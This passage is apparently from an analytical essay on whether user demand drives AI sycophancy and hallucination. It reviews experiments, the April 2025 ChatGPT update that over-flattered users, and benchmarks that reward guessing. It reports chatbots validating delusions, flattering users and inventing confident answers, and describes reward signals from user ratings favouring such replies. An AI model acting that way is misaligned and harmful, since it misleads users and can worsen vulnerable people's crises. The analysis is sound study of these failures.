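Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give users about as much validation as they want. Approval would rise with agreement up to that amount, which economists call a bliss point, and fall beyond it. All the results in the table are consistent with this idea.

Naveed and Fain's experiment comes closest to testing whether approval peaks and then falls as an AI becomes more sycophantic, because it compares four levels of sycophancy using the same topics and questions. Approval rises from the objective version to the baseline and then levels off, with no clear fall. But with only about 50 people for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a change of one or two tenths of a point. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 10,000 conversations, enough to detect a much smaller fall. Together, the two experiments suggest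 a broad plateau more than a sharp peak.

If that is right, a company could reduce sycophancy a little while losing almost no approval. Suppose that an ordinary chatbot is exactly at the peak and that satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from it. Going all the way to Naveed and Fain's objective version lowers satisfaction by 0.64 points. Going a quarter of the way would then lower it by a sixteenth of that, or 0.04 points, and going halfway would lower it by 0.16. A company might not notice a 0.04-point drop in an A/B test. The curve is an assumption, and a company would have to measure its own.

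The same curve implies that demand would discourage a company from making its chatbot much more sycophantic, but would also penalise it for making the chatbot much less so. It isn't clear that the current level is safe. Naveed and Fain's baseline gave up many correct answers under pressure, and if customers were content with it, demand would give the company no reason to change that. But the baseline in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment improved people's decisions on average, so a sycophantic chatbot can still leave its users better off than no chatbot.

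The level of agreement people like most may differ between settings. None of these experiments tested whether people discussing their own behaviour would like more agreement than current models give them. Cheng and colleagues' approving AI was roughly as agreeable as those models, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared theirs with neutral and challenging versions instead of an ordinary chatbot. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study felt increasingly understood, which suggests that people's taste for agreement may increase with use. A three-minute conversation could not reveal such a change. OpenAI's A/B tests of its April 2025 update also looked favourable, even though the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

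An average can also hide very different tastes. Nearly half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment did not choose the sycophantic AI, and some of them wanted an AI that would argue with them. A company could serve both groups by letting users choose a style. That would help people who know they want criticism, but a majority would probably still choose the style that affirms them, including some who most need to hear an objection.

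### What people say they want

People do not usually ask for flattery. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale that asked people what they expected of AI, and they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be if they discussed a personal situation with either an AI or someone close to them. Participants considered practical advice and new perspectives as important from an AI as from a friend or relative, but understanding and validation much less important from an AI. Yet when other participants tried three AIs, a majority chose the one that specialised in understanding and validation.

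Economists tend to trust what people choose over what they say, because people can say they want something without having to act on it. That rule works best for qualities a buyer can observe. The clerk might want the truth and still choose the flattering chatbot because she mistakes its praise for an honest opinion. Her choice would then show that she likes good news, but not that she would choose the same chatbot if she knew it was flattering her. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment saw only the names Model A, B and C. A better test of what people want would tell them, before they chose, which AI had instructions to agree with them.

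### Ratings and complaints outside the laboratory

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of the same preference among real users of Anthropic's Claude. Sharma had led a 2023 study which found that people's ratings can favour agreement over truth. The new study used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values.

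Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory that others were persecuting him. In others, it gave a confident verdict when users asked whether a partner was manipulative, or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, and users mostly built on what it told them instead of questioning it.

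In ratings that users had chosen to submit, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of risk. OpenAI has used thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal, and training on ratings like these could make a model more likely to behave in ways that put users at risk. More careful training may not fully prevent this. In tests, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

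These ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment. Only some users submit feedback, and they may differ from the rest. The same users did not also rate a more cautious answer for comparison, so a thumbs-up may reflect gratitude for a well-written message or relief at having someone to talk to. The researchers measured potential harm and could seldom see what users did afterwards. They give a tension between short-term preferences and long-term interests as one possible explanation for the ratings, and a lasting human wish to defer to someone else as another.

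In a small number of conversations, users reported what happened afterward. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and regretted it at once because it did not sound like them. A thumbs-up clicked when the draft appeared would not have reflected that regret. Others had adopted false beliefs and mostly kept them, so even a rating collected weeks later might have missed the problem.

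People who notice sycophancy often dislike it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users complained about replies that opened by calling their question beautiful or perfect. One wrote about wanting to scream and just get an answer. Others worried that constant approval would make anxious people more anxious, or persuade lonely people to cut themselves off from friends who disagreed with them.

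Some users had found ways to test whether the chatbot was just agreeing with them. One person who relied on it for a start-up deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that it endorsed them all. Others asked the same question with a different slant, pretended to be someone else, or compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini. The clerk could run a similar test by describing her houseplant business as a friend's idea that she thinks is foolish. If the chatbot agrees that it is foolish, she has reason to doubt its earlier praise. Few people are likely to test an answer they enjoyed.

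Noshin and colleagues searched for posts containing words related to sycophancy, so their sample probably heavily overrepresents people who had noticed it and minded it. Even so, some users who were isolated, or coping with trauma or poor mental health, sought affirmation and valued it. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against eliminating sycophancy altogether. But some of what these users valued may have been warmth and support that the facts justified, which is not sycophancy.

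The complaints were often about flattery, the most visible part of sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, flattery was the weakest predictor of how a conversation would affect people's decisions, and the balance of arguments for and against their leaning was the strongest. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in an AI. A company responding to these complaints could therefore remove the compliments, keep the one-sided arguments and end up with a chatbot that people trusted more.

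## What happened when ChatGPT was tuned to what users liked?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that they mocked it. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI published two explanations of what had gone wrong, a brief one in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that adds a good deal to the company's account.

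### Why OpenAI released it

Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said that when OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, some colleagues asked why usage would matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company.

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. This update combined changes meant to improve the use of feedback, the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

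Several changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer to the payroll clerk at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while the signal from users' clicks scores the frank answer at 4 and the flattering one at 9. With a weight of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on clicks, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. Now suppose each of three changes shifts another 0.08 of the weight to clicks. The frank answer still wins after one or two changes, but after all three the flattering answer wins by about 7.0 to 6.6, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

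The engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, the winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

As a final check, a team called Model Behavior, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to each candidate to see whether it seemed right. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

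On either account, OpenAI had to choose between its staff's judgement and its metrics. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although it had published guidelines against sycophantic behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Its safety checks were mainly for harm that a malicious user might do. The testers therefore had no sycophancy score to weigh against the good A/B results, and OpenAI released HH.

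### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Users immediately began posting examples of absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other answers were more alarming. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

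By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

People in the A/B test liked HH, but the public apparently hated it. One possible explanation is that most users liked it and a small minority complained. Suppose only one person in 10,000 disliked HH enough to complain in public. A trial with 100,000 people would have produced ten complaints, which OpenAI might never have seen. Among the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, the same rate would have produced 50,000 complaints, which could have been overwhelming.

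Another possibility is that people changed their minds once they saw what the chatbot told others. A clerk in an A/B test sees only the praise for her own houseplant business, and she may well think she deserves it. Once everyone had HH, she could also see a screenshot of it praising a soggy cereal cafe, and realise that its praise was little evidence that her own business was good. This fits Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that preferences might shift once people can recognise flattery.

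OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That may be true, but the appeal of flattery does not always wear off quickly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it. HH was public for only a few days, which gave users little time to tire of it.

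### What the rollback restored

OpenAI went back to a version called GG, which it had first released in late March. The company described it to the public as more balanced. But Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and programming. Going back far enough to remove the flattery would also have removed those improvements.

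Signs of trouble with ChatGPT had appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. These people were not complaining, and any measure of satisfaction would have ranked them among OpenAI's happiest customers.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine people went to hospital and three died, and some families have since sued. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many involved GG. But they suggest that removing HH left a serious problem in place. Anyone could see the compliments, and users made fun of them, but it is much harder for other people to notice when a chatbot spends weeks agreeing with one person's theory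 that he lives in a simulation.

Such cases are also nearly invisible in an A/B test. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a trial of 100,000. If the new version made those 70 people talk to ChatGPT all night, measured usage would rise slightly, which would count in the version's favour. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unwell people may have used it more, but either way, heavy use was weak evidence that the product was helping them.

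### A safer model that felt colder

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models that October. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis line. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, though it responded less well to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

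*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, which researchers rarely do because it is slow. Another AI model played a user with ideas about vaccine conspiracies, time distortions or a special destiny. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 rounds and graded each reply. Harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion or raising the emotional stakes, was about three times as common with GPT-4o as with GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The study covered only 14 scenarios, and its graders agreed with each other only moderately.

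When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. People would need time to adjust if a company withdrew any tool without much warning, so the outcry was not purely a demand for flattery.

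Warmth and sycophancy are different, but they seem hard to separate in practice. There is evidence that training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic and less accurate. A company that makes its model friendlier in response to complaints about coldness may therefore unintentionally bring back some of the sycophancy.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could now relax some restrictions. Customers would be able to choose a friendlier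 personality, and adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

OpenAI changed the personality of its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gave users more ways to customise it, including styles such as "Friendly" and controls for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. OpenAI said that complaints from GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped these models. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February.

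More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, as Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, and one woman told the BBC that she had cried over the loss of her AI husband. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained about the short notice. OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o to software developers. Some users were building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

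OpenAI justified the retirement by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the company had restored it only for paying subscribers. If, say, one user in twenty was paying, and OpenAI's percentage covered everyone, then only about 2% of eligible users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. They also had to select it deliberately, because it was no longer the default. With the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had the previous autumn, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people, so retiring the model could upset many people despite its small share of use.

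OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company was also cutting side projects at the time, and *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions concern about the risks to society and to the company's reputation. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that adult mode still had no launch date in September. Some adults clearly wanted this product. OpenAI had seen how attached people could become when the companion app Replika ran on its technology, and in 2021 it had banned developers from using its models for adult content. As far as the reports show, the people who stopped adult mode in 2026 were mostly not its prospective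 customers.

OpenAI also kept removing habits that users could easily spot. TechRound reports that in mid-March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing". ChatGPT had been ending replies with cliffhangers, such as an offer to reveal three more things. These presumably encouraged people to send another message, so the change may have reduced usage somewhat.

### How sycophantic ChatGPT is now

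Klem and Peters (2026) made the most direct recent comparison in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They tested four chatbots as the public uses them, and checked whether each one validated the writer of a post, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account of the situation. Each chatbot received 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, again by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

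They also gave each chatbot 1,000 other conflicts, told once from each side. In one, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asked whether she had been wrong to go. They counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it told both of them they were not at fault. The table combines all four measures and compares the consumer products with the programming interface (API) that developers use to access the same models.

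| Chatbot | Sycophantic in the consumer product | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

ChatGPT had the highest rate in the consumer product, at four-fifths of its answers. Those answers are not necessarily harmful, because validating someone's feelings or putting criticism gently is often just good manners. But in the conflicts told from both sides, where the rate is hardest to explain as politeness, ChatGPT's was 24 percentage points higher in the consumer product than through the API. Consumer products often come with extra instructions to be warm and supportive, which may explain the difference, but the study could not identify the cause.

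OpenAI's models look better when the dispute is about facts. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model play a stubborn user who believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and argue with each chatbot for up to 25 rounds. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way least of the four commercial models, but by the end it had endorsed the falsehood, or failed to correct it at the start, on 65% of the questions. The others ranged from 74% to 97%. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25%, which is probably closer to what happens in ordinary use, since few people would argue for 25 rounds.

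Tang and colleagues tested a model with a minimal system prompt rather than the consumer product, so ChatGPT itself might have given in more or less often. Klem and Peters tested a different OpenAI model, and both models are older than the GPT-6 series. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints in September 2026 that the flattery was as bad as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

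After the rollback, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. Outsiders have had trouble checking whether it kept those promises. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for hallucinations, deception and mental health, but the chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment have none for sycophancy. The company may still test for it under another heading or without publishing the results.

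### Did demand cause the failure or correct it?

There is a good case that demand caused it. OpenAI added users' clicks to the training, chose the candidate version that users preferred and came back to, and released it despite its own testers' doubts because of those results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams investigated and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The Code Orange six months later suggests that the pressure continued after the danger was known.

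People who trust markets more can point to how quickly OpenAI rolled back the update without a regulator ordering it to. Users complained on Friday, OpenAI had changed its mind by Sunday, and ordinary users had the old version back by Tuesday. Users may also have been right to complain that GPT-5 was cold, if some of that coldness was merely unpleasant and had nothing to do with safety.

These readings are compatible, because users influenced OpenAI in different ways at different times. Users who clicked a thumbs-up were judging one answer, usually about themselves, while those who complained that weekend had dozens of screenshots to help them judge how the chatbot behaved towards everyone. The complaints quickly led OpenAI to address the faults that screenshots could show, but they had much less effect on GG, which remained the default even though Altman thought it too sycophantic.

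Demand also does not explain why OpenAI was so badly prepared. Anthropic wanted satisfied customers too, and it had been testing for sycophancy for three years. OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that April. Part of the problem may not have come from users' ratings. An OpenAI model designer wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and changing the system prompt on Sunday night removed much of the harm before the rollback began. A better system prompt can hide a fault that came from training, so the thumbs-up signal may still have contributed, but it is hard to tell how much of the flattery it caused.

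OpenAI could probably settle several of these questions, but it has not published the figures. Outsiders do not know how much HH raised daily return, how GG had performed on the same test, or whether usage fell during the weekend of the complaints. They also do not know whether GPT-5 failed to connect with users because it agreed with them less, because rivals had improved, or because people missed a model they were used to. Outside tests also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared its behaviour with results from an August test by Sam Paech, a member of the team. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour. By October, protective behaviour was more common than harmful behaviour, although the model's name had not changed.

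The number of people who cancelled their subscriptions is also unknown. It would be hard to interpret without their reasons, since it would include both anyone who left in April because ChatGPT flattered them and anyone who left in August because it had stopped.

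## Does the market reward an AI for saying it does not know?

Suppose the payroll clerk asks her chatbot what share of subscribers cancel a houseplant box within six months, and the chatbot has no reliable figure. It could answer "about 18%", which she can type into her business plan. Or it could say that it does not know and suggest asking people who already sell such boxes. The second answer is better for her if she is about to give up her salary. But she can't tell that the 18% is a guess, so she will probably find the first answer more helpful.

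### What an expression of doubt has to convey

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but calibration alone does not make that confidence useful. One chatbot might claim to be 70% sure of every answer and be right 70% of the time. Another might claim to be 95% sure of half its answers and 45% sure of the rest, and be right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time overall, but only the second shows the user which answers to check. Researchers call this ability discrimination. A chatbot needs it to abstain well, because otherwise it will decline questions it could have answered and guess at ones it should have declined.

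Language models contain some information about whether their answers are correct. A model taking a multiple-choice test assigns a probability to each option, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) cites several studies in which the chosen answer's probability was a reasonable guide to whether it was correct. Users normally see only the model's words, which convey much less of this information.

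Hedging was only a weak sign of error in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). The paper's figures imply that about 44 of every 100 answers in the study were wrong. The models hedged 11 of those, along with 6 of the 56 right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but three-quarters of the errors came with no hedge. A user who tried to tell a right answer from a wrong one by how sure it sounded would have succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

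The models did no better when a question was incomplete, for example if the clerk asked for a tax deadline without naming a country. They sometimes asked what the user meant. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

### Why tests teach models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers have been rewarding hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, mostly without meaning to. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

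The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate large amounts of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name predicts her birthday. Kalai and a colleague had earlier shown that the share of such facts a model gets wrong just after pretraining should be at least about as large as the share that appear only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should invent an answer to at least about a fifth of birthday questions. This would happen even if every statement in the text were true, and customers have no influence on it.

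Later in training, developers can teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests they use to measure progress discourage them from doing so. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but it may still score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented details.

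Suppose a model is 40% sure of an answer. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess earns 0.4 points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so the model should guess, even if it is only 1% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should instead include a confidence target, *t*, and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1−*t*) points. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A guess then earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. A guess breaks even when the model's confidence equals the target.

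| Confidence target (*t*) | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a guess when 40% sure | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | 0 |

Some exams for people already penalise wrong answers, including entrance exams in India and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the established AI tests to do the same, because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh all the others. They contrast hallucination with some models' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One test was enough to fix that habit because dropping the word did not lower a model's other scores, but a model that stops guessing loses points on almost every test its developer cares about.

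This theory is about tests rather than customers, and it does not measure how much of the guessing in today's products comes from test scores. It is relevant to demand because companies advertise their scores and some customers use them to choose products. If the scores don't measure abstention, companies will put their effort elsewhere, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. Web search only reduces the problem, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

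### How people respond to doubt

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. A company that chose the version people trusted more would have removed the hedge, even though it helped them answer correctly.

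Without such cues, people tend to trust AI too much. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a chatbot's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, depending on the model and question type. Most participants knew too little about the exam subjects to judge the answers, and they overestimated how often the chatbot was right. Longer explanations made participants more confident but did not make the answers more accurate.

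The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that the opening words matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the size of the errors may have changed. But the experiment shows that a developer can make a model's wording more honest by using information the model already has, and that doing so helps users.

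An AI's stated confidence can also mislead people. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw an AI's answer with its stated confidence, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their average confidence rose from 69% to 85%. They could truthfully have said that the AI helped them, even though their overconfidence had grown from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

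*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people respond differently depending on how an AI displays its uncertainty. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them find its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. Marking the relationships between parts of an answer also made them less confident, but it led them to follow fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the AI's stated uncertainty as a substitute for checking. A company could therefore add a display that looks responsible but makes its users less careful.

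Admitting ignorance also seems to lower users' satisfaction. In one of the experiments on refusals, people rated an AI's made-up answers above its refusals that came with an explanation. People have little chance in a single session to discover that an answer was made up and change their minds, but single-session ratings are the easiest kind for companies to collect.

### From ratings to training

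Human ratings can teach a model to sound sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues found that models seldom express uncertainty and that people rely on them too much as a result. They also found that the people who produced preference data for training chatbots were biased against answers that expressed doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on other research, describes how reward models inherit this bias. A chatbot can then score higher by sounding more confident, even if it is no more accurate.

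Raters are sometimes right to prefer confidence. If two answers are correct, the one without three sentences of caveats is better. The preference does harm when the confident answer is wrong and the rater does not check it. This is probably common when a company pays people to compare hundreds of answers on unfamiliar subjects. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters can often recognise.

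### How often current models guess

If customers and test scores both penalize abstention, we would expect every successful model to guess when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures whether models do this with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. The original version had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). One asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place. The model cannot search the web. The testers instruct it to answer only if it is confident, and tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong.

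Artificial Analysis calculates a model's "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of questions the model got wrong by the number it did not get fully right, which includes wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. "Guess rate" is a clearer name. A guess rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half the questions it did not get fully right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

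Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported guess rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude and GPT models ran at "max" effort, which lets a model do the most reasoning before it answers. The Gemini models ran at "high", the top setting available for Argon.

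Models that guess more also get more questions right. For four models, the firm's figures are enough to calculate roughly how many questions out of 100 each got right and wrong. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last two columns apply Kalai and colleagues' penalties for targets of 0.75 and 0.9.

| Model | Guess rate | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 3 | Score if an error costs 9 |
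|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68 | 22 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17.3 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 4.6 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2.1 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 is the best choice for someone who doesn't much mind wrong answers, and Argon is the best choice if one error cancels out nine right answers. Carbon gets ten more questions right than Argon and about two and a half more wrong, so it is the better of the two unless an error cancels out more than about four right answers. These comparisons assume that the models would behave the same way if their instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, but some might guess less.

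The rates also depend on the questions. Argon's rate was 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the older question set, and 4% a month later, after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, going from 51% to 50%. A model that knows more also faces a harder test in one respect, because the questions it still can't answer are the most obscure.

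### Does the market punish abstention?

The range from 4% to 69% is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, that no leading company can risk offering a model that abstains, and Google evidently thought it could. Argon did far better than Google's earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on the firm's tests overall, but it was right 5 percentage points less often on the older questions. Google seems to have given up some right answers to avoid many more wrong ones.

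But the results don't show that customers rewarded Google for this. When Artificial Analysis tested Argon and Carbon, only selected users had access to them, so most customers could not yet choose them. The wide range may even mean that most customers don't care whether a model guesses, which would leave each developer free to follow its own views. The test also measures only answers given from memory, so someone using a chatbot with web search may see far fewer guesses than it suggests.

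OpenAI's record is mixed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of them at OpenAI, yet two months after it came out, Jackson, Keating and colleagues measured a guess rate of 81% for GPT-5. By June 2026 the rate for GPT-5.5 was 86%, according to Artificial Analysis figures quoted on a personal blog, in arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). The rate had fallen to 51% with GPT-6 Astra by September, then rose again with GPT-6.2. It is not clear whether the sharp fall between June and September was due to customers, rivals or OpenAI's own researchers, or was a side effect of other improvements.

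Some customers notice when a model hallucinates. Developers' complaints about GPT-6.2 in its first days included a higher rate of hallucination, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. OpenAI evidently thinks hallucination matters to buyers too, because it advertises its own hallucination rate. Fortune (2026) reports that the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. The same revision lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance.

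A customer who saw 2% in OpenAI's announcement and 50% from Artificial Analysis might reasonably have been confused. The figures measure different things: Artificial Analysis deliberately asks questions that models find hard, and its figure excludes the ones they get right. But a seller that can choose its own measure will tend to choose a flattering one, and few customers will look up how either figure was calculated.

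### Tests that give credit for abstaining

The tests have started to change since Kalai and colleagues criticised them. AA-Omniscience's headline score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which puts Carbon first among the four models in the table. Artificial Analysis's newer tests include a set of multiple-choice exam questions with an option to decline.

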